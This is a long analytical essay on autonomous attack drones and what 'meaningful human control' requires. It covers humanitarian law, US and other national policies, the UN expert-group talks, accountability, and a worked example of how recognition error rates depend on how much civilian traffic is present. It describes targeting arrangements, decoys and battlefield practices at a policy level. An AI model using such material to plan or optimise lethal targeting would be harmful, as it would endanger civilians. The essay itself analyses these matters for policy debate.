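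Article 36's *UK government* proposes that states negotiate what counts as meaningful human control and then prohibit weapons that fall short. Other legal standards, including the ban on excessive civilian harm, also need judgement, and the alternatives to "meaningful human control" are not obviously clearer. Britain later adopted the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement". Campaigners quoted in Article 36's *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”* welcomed it as a recognition that there is a line but criticised its lack of detail.

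Researchers have begun trying to measure meaningful human control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines drivers' reports of how much control they feel they have in partly automated cars with measurements of how they and the cars behave. A similar approach would be possible with drone operators, but an operator who has never seen the software fail may wrongly feel fully in control of it.

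The vagueness of "meaningful human control" is a weakness, though mostly when people use the phrase alone. A rule that "an operator must have meaningful control" is hard to enforce. It is much easier to check that a drone cannot search for more than ten minutes, that it aborts if it loses contact, or that an operator handles no more than a set number of strike requests an hour. Such limits would need to differ between weapons and places, and tracking and tracing give a reason for choosing one limit over another. Diplomats have recently moved away from that kind of detail. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the UN text agreed in September kept human judgement and control but dropped its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

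### Does it ask more of drones than of artillery or mines?

Another criticism is that armies already use weapons that nobody controls after firing. A gunner may never see the target and cannot call back an ordinary shell if a civilian walks into its path. A landmine explodes whether a soldier or a farmer sets it off. The critics ask why a drone that can recognise a tank should need a person to approve its attack if armies may use these weapons.

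Swarmer's founder likened responsibility for a swarm to responsibility for rocket artillery, which is a harder comparison to answer. But a person chooses where an ordinary shell should land and roughly when, and it usually arrives within a minute or two. When a drone searches for two hours, its software determines both the place and the time of the attack. The relevant difference is how much the person leaves undecided at launch. By that standard, the five-minute Swedish mission is fairly close to artillery, and it would be inconsistent to condemn it merely because software steered the drone.

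Mines leave the time and victim of an attack even more uncertain than most drones do, since they can wait for years and explode under anyone. That is a poor argument for leniency toward drones, because many states regard mines as a problem for the same reason, and being more selective than a mine is a low standard for a drone that can fly into a town. Anews notes that the convention under which states are discussing autonomous weapons already has a protocol on mines.

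The comparison does show that the demand for control should also apply to weapons that don't use AI. Article 36 itself discussed older automatic weapons in 2013, including ship-mounted anti-missile guns and munitions that use sensors to find vehicles. Governments defended these weapons by arguing that the operator understood how the sensors worked and controlled where or for how long they were active. A drone crew could make the same defence, provided it can predict what the camera and software will treat as a target.

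## What do law and policy require of the human?

International humanitarian law applies to every drone attack in an armed conflict, but no treaty in force deals specifically with autonomous weapons or limits how many drones one person may command. The law places duties on states, warring parties and individuals. The UN group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) provisionally agreed in its *Rolling text* (2025) that the law places none on machines.

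### Duties before and during an attack

Many of the detailed rules come from Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined it, though many of its rules on attacks also bind them as customary law. Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". For a group of drones, those people may include the officer who draws the search area, the commander who orders the launch and the operator who approves a strike.

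The duty of distinction requires these people to attack only fighters and military objectives, and to do everything feasible to verify that a target is one or the other. An operator who supervises 20 drones may have only 21 seconds for each decision. The operator cannot take longer, but the army could have launched fewer drones or added a second operator. The law sets no minimum time for a check, but it would be odd if planners could call careful verification infeasible when their own choices had made it so.

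The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Singapore's delegate stressed that this standard is forward-looking and does not require perfect prediction, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). If ten drones search a district, one assessment in advance may not cover every target, because a fuel truck might justify a risk to bystanders that an empty van would not. The commander must either set limits that make every possible strike acceptable or have someone judge each strike once the target is known.

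Planners must also choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. One operator can call off a single FPV drone, but may not notice the danger to civilians in time if three drones strike at once. The law permits weapons that nobody can recall, such as artillery shells, but planners must take this into account when they choose the place and time of the attack.

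Fighters who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight are no longer lawful targets. Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) points out in Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons* that a fighter's status can change after someone has activated the weapon. His colleague Georgia Haines doubts that current software can understand the signals involved, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). Beskrestnov says Russian software can recognise a soldier by his weapon. A drone using such software might still attack a man who has raised his hands but has a rifle on his back.

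Before anyone plans an attack, Article 36 of the protocol also requires a state to check whether a new weapon would break the law. It is less clear when a software change means an existing drone needs another check. The experts' December 2025 draft recommended a review whenever a change significantly affects how the weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets. After the experts finished their work in September 2026, France and the United States both listed the review of modified systems as unfinished work, according to the United Nations' transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. If drones need new software every six to twelve weeks, fully reviewing every update may be impractical, but an update that changes what the drone recognises as a tank could matter more than a new airframe.

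### The American directive

The best-known national policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator can override it. A drone that attacks unless someone vetoes the strike within ten seconds is therefore autonomous under the directive, even though a person is on the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

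The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop for every strike, though many people believe it does. In a 2018 paper for the UN expert group, the United States explained that human judgement need not mean manual control of the weapon. It can mean wider involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use it. A commander who chooses a small area, a type of target and a short mission could meet the standard without approving the final attack. The appropriate level of judgement depends on the weapon and the circumstances.

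Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before troops receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. Among other things, the weapon must work as expected against realistic opposition. It must also finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request new instructions. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

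The main exemptions from the senior review cover semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships with people in them against sudden or massed attacks by missiles, drones and other equipment. A similar exemption covers supervised systems that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles. The table applies these categories to some arrangements in use or under discussion for small drones.

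| Arrangement | Likely category | Senior review needed? |
|---|---|---|
| FPV that follows a vehicle the pilot has chosen | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Circling drones that attack only targets an operator assigns | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Interceptor that picks out Shaheds attacking a staffed base, with an operator able to stop it | Supervised autonomous | No |
| Attack drone that strikes a truck unless an operator vetoes it | Supervised autonomous | Yes |
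| Drone that searches an area and chooses a vehicle by itself | Autonomous | Yes |

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from review only if they have no autonomous mode. A drone like the Hornet would therefore need review if it could choose its own target after losing contact, even if operators normally chose the target.

The directive sets no maximum number of drones per operator, so one person could supervise 50 semi-autonomous drones without triggering the senior review. Because the directive is Pentagon policy and not an act of Congress, the department's leaders can rewrite it, but they cannot waive the duties of humanitarian law in the same way.

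### Britain, Ukraine, Russia and China

Britain puts more weight on legal judgement than on control of the machine. At the experts' last session, its delegate said that people must make the judgements the law requires, but human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force may need. On this view, software that keeps a drone out of a village is also a form of control, though a person has to decide whether it is good enough. RBC-Ukraine, citing a Guardian report, lists Britain among the countries that wanted a non-binding agreement.

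Ukraine's stated rule that a human decides on each strike is stricter than the American standard. The same Guardian report lists Ukraine among the states that supported a new protocol or were ready to. But a treaty that made this rule binding would be awkward for Ukraine, because some of its carrier-launched FPVs select their own targets.

Russia also accepts that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to decide what form it takes. Its delegate told the September preparatory meeting that he saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions, and that autonomous weapons have advantages that can reduce harm in war. Under this approach, another government could object that a V2U picking targets in a city breaks humanitarian law, but there would be no shared standard of human control that it could accuse Russia of failing to meet.

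China's position restricts it the least. In a 2022 paper for the UN group, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout the mission, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond human expectations. Few real drones would have all five features, and one with an off switch might not fit the description. RBC-Ukraine counts China among the countries open to a new protocol, but China has avoided committing itself. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls this "carefully cultivated ambiguity" in The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*.

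### The UN experts' wording

The main UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols already restrict mines and ban blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Their expert group held 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 to prepare elements of a possible agreement.

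The group's December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. Under the draft, states would keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command and limit their targets, area, duration and number of attacks. The software would not be allowed to significantly change its own mission without a person's involvement. People would be able to switch the weapon off in time, or it would disable or destroy itself.

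The final report, adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, refers instead to "control and human judgment". The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told the preparatory meeting that the report requires both in order to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict. Italy's delegate noted that people may exercise them directly or indirectly. The report therefore does not require a person in the loop for each strike.

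Delegates argued at length over the change of word order. Israel wanted it because "human judgment and control" could suggest continuous human control while the weapon is operating. Norway was sceptical because it already regarded the original wording as a major concession. Pakistan worried that "control" by itself could come to mean something a machine does.

The underlying disagreement was about what a person must be able to do after launch. Norway wanted people to remain able to act on their judgements, including when circumstances change. Singapore objected that an air-defence system may have only seconds to respond, too little time for a person to intervene. Norway replied that it was not asking for constant control, only that when the law requires a person to make a judgement, that person should be able to apply it to the weapon at that moment. Norway's position would seriously constrain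 an attack drone that searches for two hours, but it might change very little for an interceptor that flies for two minutes over open country.

Several practical limits also faced opposition. By the last session, the text under discussion no longer limited the number of attacks a weapon could make without renewed permission. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked to restore that limit. It would suit groups of drones particularly well, since an operator could authorise two strikes, look at the results and then decide whether to allow more.

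According to RBC-Ukraine, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement for a person to check AI-identified targets before a strike. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version also lost its references to the design and development of weapons and to ethical considerations. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

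The report gives a fairly clear description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system. In a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that whether a system counts depends on what it can do, not on its main purpose. The description covers drones that can look for tanks in general and choose which ones to attack, but not drones that can attack only a particular formation that soldiers have picked out. Swarmer's proposed ten-drone search for tanks would therefore probably count, while Pasika, in which an operator assigns each target, would not.

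None of this has legal force by itself. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the report creates no new obligations and that "must" refers only to duties a state already has.

### The arguments over a treaty

Treaty supporters argue that the existing rules are too general to produce the same limits everywhere. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches" that could weaken international law. In Human Rights Watch (2026), Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International says states need to act before autonomous weapons become an established part of military practice. Many supporters favour banning some autonomous weapons and restricting the design and use of others, which *CCW MSP 2025 WP.5* (2025), a working paper by states ready to negotiate, calls a "two-tier" approach.

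The ICRC also wants a treaty. Its delegate told the experts that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of each attack, which means they must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. However, the ICRC does not claim that the law always requires direct human control of the weapon.

The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict, as well as those that target people. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. Other autonomous weapons would be allowed to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. A tank is unlikely to change status like the civilian bus in the paper's example, which carries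 soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use.

Under the ICRC's restriction, a small drone could choose an army's armoured vehicle as a target by itself, but a person would have to decide whether to attack a civilian van that soldiers were using to carry ammunition. This is a practical response to one weakness of recognition software, which may be able to identify a van but not what it is being used for. The restriction would also rule out some lawful attacks, which helps to explain why armed forces resist it.

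The United States argues that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons and that states need to work out how to apply it. Its delegate proposed more technical discussions, voluntary exchanges about national practice, and a mandate lasting several years. WGCU reports that the United States wanted five years to draft non-binding guidelines. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected that timetable, saying states can agree on treaties within 15 months.

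Russia, like the United States, says existing law is sufficient. The American delegate welcomed further work on specific measures that states should take. Russia was willing to continue discussions but wanted to leave the methods of control to each government.

A treaty would be stronger than guidelines if the main drone powers joined it. If they stayed out, it would not bind them, though it might still influence their allies and suppliers. This is the best argument for continuing to work by consensus, although consensus also lets those powers weaken or block the result.

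### The vote and the Review Conference

In October 2026, 163 states in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament forum, voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and nine countries abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. Support for the resolution did not necessarily mean support for a treaty, or agreement on its contents. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted just over 95 countries in favour of a treaty at the Review Conference in November, according to A News.

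That conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and stalled on its first day. Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate, and the parties could not adopt an agenda. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations aimed at agreeing a treaty within a year.

The countries instead agreed on 21 November to give the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. In 2028 the group will recommend whether it should be legally binding. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu said a binding agreement was still possible, but the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, A News reported. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said technology was moving faster than diplomacy, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

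Reports differ on whether France and Germany supported binding rules. WGCU lists both among at least 50 countries calling for a timetable towards such rules, while the Guardian report describes them as favouring a non-binding text. In September, France's delegate said that his country could accept a mandate to negotiate but would work with others on a compromise, so reporters may have placed France on different sides depending on which part of its position they heard.

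States that lose patience with the talks could negotiate elsewhere. Frustration with the consensus rule led states to negotiate the Ottawa Convention on landmines outside the UN process. Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly as a forum. India and South Africa oppose moving the talks because they fear competing sets of rules.

### Who answers for a wrongful strike?

A state is responsible for unlawful attacks by its armed forces, including attacks with autonomous drones. Another state can seek redress without identifying the individual who made the mistake, but it must establish that the attack broke the law. An attack based on a reasonable mistake may be lawful. Even if the case is strong, there may be no court with the power to hear it.

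Holding an individual criminally responsible is harder. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though some courts have accepted recklessness. An operator who approves a strike on a vehicle they know is an ambulance may be guilty, but one who approves the same strike because they honestly believe software that mislabeled the ambulance as a military target probably is not.

The commander may be held responsible for the choice of weapon and where it is used. Knowingly sending a drone that cannot tell soldiers from civilians into a busy market could itself be a crime. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, but this rule fits autonomous drones badly because software cannot commit a crime.

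Developers are usually further from the attack, and a prosecutor would have to connect their work to a particular crime. A civil lawsuit may be easier, but American courts often protect military contractors that followed the government's detailed specifications and warned it of dangers they knew about. A company that hid a known fault from the army would have a much weaker defence.

In the expert group, states disagreed about whether this leaves a gap in the law. The group's chair referred to "supposed" accountability gaps, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026) argues that accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control, and Panama made a similar point at the last session. Pakistan's delegate pointed out that if the rules require only that people act with care, a diligent commander has complied even if nobody could have stopped the drone. Pakistan therefore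 wanted the rules to require both care and the ability to act.

One-to-many control can also create the opposite problem, because there is always an operator to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how a person with little real control absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

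In a civilian example of this risk, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The charge had some basis, because the driver had been looking at a phone, but Uber had chosen to put one person alone in the car to watch for rare failures, a task people do badly.

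Suppose an operator with 20 drones approves a strike on an ambulance that the software has marked as an army truck. Investigators should examine the operator's mistake, but also how many requests were waiting, what the screen showed, whether tests had revealed the software's fault, and who had assigned that many drones to one operator. If nobody could have checked the target properly in the time available, the people who designed or approved that arrangement deserve more of the blame than the operator.

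Under the December draft, states were to provide understandable controls, train people in the weapon's limits, reduce automation bias and investigate possible violations. These safeguards would help an operator who has time to use them, but would do much less for one who faces a new request every few seconds.

### Can a supplier set its own limits?

A company can ask for stricter limits than the law requires before it sells its technology. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sought assurances that the US government would not use the model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic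 asked the full court to rehear the case.

The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

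A developer may know better than the buyer where its model is likely to fail, which is a good reason to let the developer refuse uses it considers unsafe. But an army also has good reason to worry about depending on software that a supplier could alter or withdraw during a war. Contract terms are a weak safeguard in any case, because a government that dislikes one company's conditions can look for a supplier that does not impose them.

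## Is it safer to keep a person in the loop or to take them out?

Taking the person out of the loop can make a drone safer for its own crew, but there is only weak evidence that it makes drones safer for anyone else. Many of the safety gains come from letting software fly the drone, which an army can do without letting it choose the target.

### The drone's own crew

Both armies hunt drone crews. Russia's Rubikon unit specialises in tracking and killing Ukrainian operators, according to Semafor's *Russian unit targets Ukraine drone pilots* (2025). Aktuálně.cz's *Situace se otočila. Rusové nasadili obávanou speciální jednotku a likvidují operátory*, drawing on Financial Times reporting, says that Rubikon has about 5,000 people and strikes up to 10 km behind the front. It can change its teams every five hours, while Ukrainian crews are exhausted. In November 2026 Ukrainian forces struck a Rubikon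 pilot-training base in occupied Berdiansk, and their preliminary estimate was more than 30 dead, according to PRO TV Chișinău's *Atac ucrainean asupra unei baze a unității ruse de elită „Rubicon”*.

Casualty figures for operators are incomplete. UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026) reports that Brovdi disclosed his force's deaths for the first time in December: 82 soldiers between September and November, during 710,564 missions, or about one death per 8,700 missions. He did not say how many were pilots, and the figure excludes drone crews in other parts of the army. On the Russian side, a Ukrainian project has listed 1,853 drone operators killed or wounded up to 1 January 2026, according to OBOZ.UA's *Цифры стремительно растут* (2026). The project warns that its list is incomplete, partly because Russia often counts operators moved to assault units as infantry losses. Neither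 figure shows whether a drone crew is safer than an infantry squad, because neither comes with the number of people at risk.

Autonomy can protect crews because a drone with no control link does not give away its operator's position, as Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* points out. A crew that flies ten five-minute attacks by radio transmits for 50 minutes. If the drones needed no link, the crew could launch all ten and leave.

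An army can protect its drone operators and still have a person decide whether to strike. A fibre-optic drone sends no radio signal for the enemy to trace, and an operator who watches a Hornet's video over Starlink can be far from the front. Autonomy also doesn't protect the people who carry and arm the drones. Ukrainian operator Kateryna Avdieieva told Ward, in *‘In war you can’t start over’*, that the crew that relieved hers at one position ended up in a firefight with Russian infantry.

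Handling the explosives is dangerous too. In September 2026 an Israeli FPV drone called the Atalef crashed during take-off inside an army post in Gaza. Two of its operators picked it up several minutes later and it exploded, killing both, according to The Times of Israel's *Two reservists killed in IDF drone explosion accident during operations in Gaza*. Israel National News' *They tried to move it to safety* (2026) later reported that the two had switched off the remote control and were moving the drone away from other soldiers. A drone that chose its own targets would have needed the same explosive charge and people to handle it.

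### The strain of killing by screen

Studies of American drone operators give mixed evidence of psychological harm. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which 8.2 per cent of US Army drone operators developed post-traumatic stress disorder within 24 months, compared with a typical 10 to 18 per cent of deployed combat troops. The operators' rate may be lower partly because the diagnosis normally requires exposure to a threat that many of them never face. Crews who carried out strikes reported more guilt and distress than crews who only did reconnaissance, although the two groups' rates of diagnosed disorder may not differ much.

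These results may not apply to FPV crews, who watch their targets up close until impact and may be under attack themselves. Adevărul's *Sindromul „cerului sfâșiat”. Cum remodelează dronele psihicul militarilor* summarises an article by Valentin Kovalski, a Ukrainian reserve officer, who says that no representative study of Ukrainian FPV crews' mental health exists. Individual accounts vary widely. Some former pilots interviewed in The Kyiv Independent's *'You try not to look at the face'* called killing routine work, and one compared it to scoring a point in a game. Dmytro Havinskyi, who flew Mavics until 2023, avoided looking at soldiers' faces but still felt something "lingering somewhere inside" him.

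A drone that attacks by itself would spare the pilot the final seconds of video, but somebody would still have to look at the results unless the army chose not to check them. Having one operator control many drones might also concentrate the strain on fewer people. Some of the former pilots saw about ten soldiers killed in a day. If one of five such pilots took over the strikes of the other four, those four would be spared, but the remaining pilot would see about 50 deaths a day.

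### Friendly troops

People often misidentify drones in the air. Forsal.pl's *Ukraiński operator zestrzelił amerykański dron! Potem to jeszcze opublikował* describes a Ukrainian interceptor operator who shot down an American-made Switchblade 600, an attack drone supplied to Ukraine, because he mistook it for a Russian V2U. The video then appeared online as a successful interception. Most drones at the front have no system that identifies them as friendly.

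Ukrainian soldiers deliberately destroy drones, including their own side's, because waiting to find out whose they are could be fatal. They shoot at them, jam every frequency or cut the cables of fibre-optic drones with scissors, according to UNIAN's *Українські бійці в хаосі війни знищують власні дрони* (2026), which cites Business Insider. A manager at the manufacturer Frontline Robotics called friendly fire and friendly jamming one of the main causes of equipment losses at the front, but the number of drones lost this way is unclear.

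Holding fire can also be a mistake. In January 2024, an enemy drone killed American troops at the Tower 22 base. It may have got through because the defenders mistook it for an American drone returning to base, according to preliminary reports cited in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024).

Software does not panic, and it could compare an approaching drone with a record of every friendly flight. Stepanenko notes that Ukraine's Delta system already has an application that operators use to plan missions and avoid friendly fire. But a drone without a link cannot check such a record and has to rely on the data it had at launch. A patrol walking at 4 km/h could cover 8 km in the two hours a V2U can stay in the air, so the drone's map of friendly positions could be badly wrong by the time it attacks.

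The case for automation is stronger when a piloted drone loses its link, because the drone may then fall or strike anywhere. If jamming brought down drones at the rate Jajcay's team experienced, 1,000 sorties would leave about 310 armed drones on the ground in unplanned places, where soldiers or farmers might find them. Software could keep a drone on the target its pilot picked, bring it back or crash it on empty ground. Each of these would make people on the ground safer without requiring the drone to choose a target. A drone that loses its link and looks for something else to attack creates a new danger.

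### Civilians

Most civilians known to have been killed by small drones in Ukraine died in attacks by drones with human pilots. The Straits Times' *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks* (2026) reports that the UN human rights office counted 418 people killed and 2,437 injured by short-range drones in the first half of 2026, up from 218 and 1,511 a year earlier. Bluewin's *UN* (2026) gives almost the same total of 2,800 casualties for drones that pilots fly using video goggles, so the two reports almost certainly describe the same attacks. Interfax-Ukraine's *At least 372 civilians killed in Russian attacks on Ukraine in Oct* (2026) reports that short-range drones still caused 19 per cent of civilian casualties in October, or about 450.

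These figures show that a person at the controls does not guarantee restraint, but not how many of the victims the pilots mistook for soldiers and how many they attacked knowingly. Both sides deny targeting civilians. Whether the attacks were mistakes or deliberate matters because software might reduce mistakes, for example by letting a drone attack only tanks, but an army that wanted to hit civilians would not buy a drone with that limit.

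The three deaths in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 were not purely a machine error, because people had sent the drone to attack a petrol station. Hindustan Times reports that the developers had trained its software to look for objects such as propane tanks, and that on the way to the station the drone hit the wall of an apartment building where people were sheltering. The software may have recognised its target correctly but failed to fly over the building. Even perfect recognition would not have changed the decision to attack a petrol station in a city.

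The difference between three deaths and the 418 in the UN count does not show that autonomous drones are safer, because Russia flies many more piloted drones. A fair comparison would need the number of flights of each kind over similar places.

A little evidence comes from larger weapons. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined American strikes in Somalia after the Pentagon introduced Project Maven, which uses AI to find people and vehicles in drone video. He found that civilian harm rose, and found no evidence that Maven reduced it. This doesn't prove that the AI caused the increase, because the number and type of strikes can change for other reasons. But it counts against the assumption that better detection automatically protects civilians.

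### A recogniser on two roads

Even if a drone's software flags 90 per cent of military vehicles as targets and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of civilian ones, the danger depends on how many civilian vehicles are around.

On a road with 10 military and 90 civilian vehicles, the software correctly flags nine military vehicles and wrongly flags, on average, 4.5 civilian ones. A third of its 13.5 flags are therefore civilian. On a road with 90 military and 10 civilian vehicles, it flags 81 military vehicles and half a civilian one, so under 1 per cent of its flags are civilian. The software is identical in both cases. In general, with *M* military and *C* civilian vehicles:

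civilian share of flags = 0.05*C* / (0.9*M* + 0.05*C*)

The last two columns of the table show what happens if a person reviews every flag, catches some of the wrong ones and never rejects a right one.

| Military / civilian vehicles | Right flags | Wrong flags | Civilian share, no review | Reviewer catches half the errors | Reviewer catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 99 | 0.9 | 4.95 | 85% | 73% | 52% |
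| 10 / 90 | 9 | 4.5 | 33% | 20% | 9% |
| 50 / 50 | 45 | 2.5 | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| 90 / 10 | 81 | 0.5 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

On the mostly civilian road, a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of errors helps a great deal, but nearly one approved strike in 11 would still hit a civilian vehicle. The reviewer would have to catch about 99 per cent of errors to make approved strikes there as reliable as unreviewed strikes on the mostly military road. Choosing where to use the drone can therefore matter more than adding a reviewer.

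Real reviewers may do worse than the table suggests. The vehicles that software misidentifies are often ones that a person would misidentify too, such as a green farm truck in poor light, and automation bias makes people less likely to object. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, according to Shabibi. A commander then called in an attack on it. A survivor told the American broadcaster NPR that the three men inside were farm labourers on their way home. The other two died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. If his account is right, having a person in the loop did not protect these civilians after the software detected their vehicle.

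Designers can also make the software more cautious. If a stricter setting flagged only 70 per cent of military vehicles but 1 per cent of civilian ones, the civilian share of flagged vehicles on the first road would fall from 33 to 11 per cent. That is nearly as good as using a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the errors, but the drones would miss two more of the ten military vehicles, and an army under pressure may not accept that.

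A low civilian share of strikes can also hide the risk to each civilian. In the example, every civilian vehicle has a 5 per cent chance of being flagged on either road, so a family evacuating from a village is in equal danger on both. The mostly military road is safer overall only because fewer civilians use it.

The example suggests that drones that choose their own target vehicles should be used, if at all, only where almost everything that moves is military. Commanders cannot assume this of the whole front. According to Bluewin, drone attacks have made walking a dog or going to the market life-threatening in many border areas, which means people still do both. The mix of military and civilian traffic can also change within hours, for example when a road opens for evacuation.

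The 90 and 5 per cent figures are invented. Neither CSIS nor Stepanenko gives a rate of mistaken identification in combat, and the hit rates CSIS reports cannot substitute for one, because a precise strike on the wrong truck may count as a hit. A commander would need to know how often the system wrongly flags civilian vehicles in the particular area, season and light.

### Decoys and disguise

An enemy can change those rates deliberately. In Zaporizhzhia, defenders have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. If the sheeting works, the drone might crash after failing to find the tanks, or it might go on to another object of the same type, so protecting one petrol station could put another at risk.

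Decoys can fool both people and software, but a person can also use information from outside the image, which software that only processes the image cannot do. For example, an operator who knows that a unit left the area yesterday has reason to doubt that a row of motionless tanks is real.

Disguise is a bigger problem for civilians than decoys are. If soldiers start to move ammunition in ordinary vans, their enemy has a motive to train its software to attack vans. The software may then correctly flag more vans carrying ammunition, but it will also flag more civilian vans by mistake.

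### One error in every drone

Drones running the same software tend to make the same mistake, while pilots make different ones. Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones a day and each pilot has a 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong target, so the army makes about ten wrong strikes a day. Now suppose software replaces the pilots. It makes no mistakes on 99 days out of 100, but gets every target wrong on the hundredth, after a faulty update or the first snow. The average is still ten wrong strikes a day, but all 1,000 happen on the same day.

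A real fault is unlikely to be that complete, but the example shows why a good average in testing is not enough and why an army should try an update on a few drones first.

On the other hand, an army can correct software everywhere at once, which it cannot do with 1,000 pilots. It can also ground a whole fleet, as the Israeli military did after the Atalef accident, when it temporarily stopped using all small drones that carry explosives. That fault was not in targeting, but the case shows that an army can fail to act on warnings. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF drone involved in recent fatal accident has history of failures* reports, citing the broadcaster N12, that drones of the same type had already failed to detonate at least seven times and had exploded during examination in three other incidents in 2025.

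A targeting fault could be harder to notice in a drone that runs without supervision. A soldier who handles a faulty drone can report it, but if a drone with no video link hits a farm truck 50 km away, its operators may record nothing or assume the strike succeeded. Unsupervised drones therefore need more checking afterwards, for instance by a reconnaissance drone that looks at a sample of the targets.

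### Soldiers who surrender or are wounded

A drone that attacks people has to distinguish an armed soldier from one who has surrendered or can no longer fight. In many places, a soldier may have no human enemy nearby to surrender to. A captured Russian soldier quoted by CSIS said he saw only drones on the battlefield until he surrendered.

Human pilots do not always spare such people. In 2023 Havinskyi received an order to kill a Russian soldier who was crawling for cover with what looked like a serious leg wound. He dropped a second grenade, although he told the Kyiv Independent that finishing off the wounded was "not right". Another former pilot said he had come to see the practice as necessary. Nadia Volkova, who directs the Ukrainian Legal Advisory Group, responded that drones have not changed the law protecting soldiers who are out of the fight, and that a blanket order to finish off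 the wounded is likely to violate that law.

A machine would not act out of hatred or revenge, as some supporters of autonomy argue, but this helps a wounded soldier only if the machine recognises the wound and has instructions to hold fire. Havinskyi could see that the man was hurt, so he was able to disobey, and a court could ask why he did not. Software that classifies every human shape as a target does not identify the wounded, so it cannot spare them. Volkova also notes that video of the strikes makes violations easier to prove, and a drone without a video link may not provide that video.

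The first known deaths from fully autonomous drones occurred in 2024, when ten Ukrainian drones attacked a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026, *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*). The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the method, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". A commander cannot rely on drones used this way to spare someone who raises their hands to surrender.

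### Escalation between states

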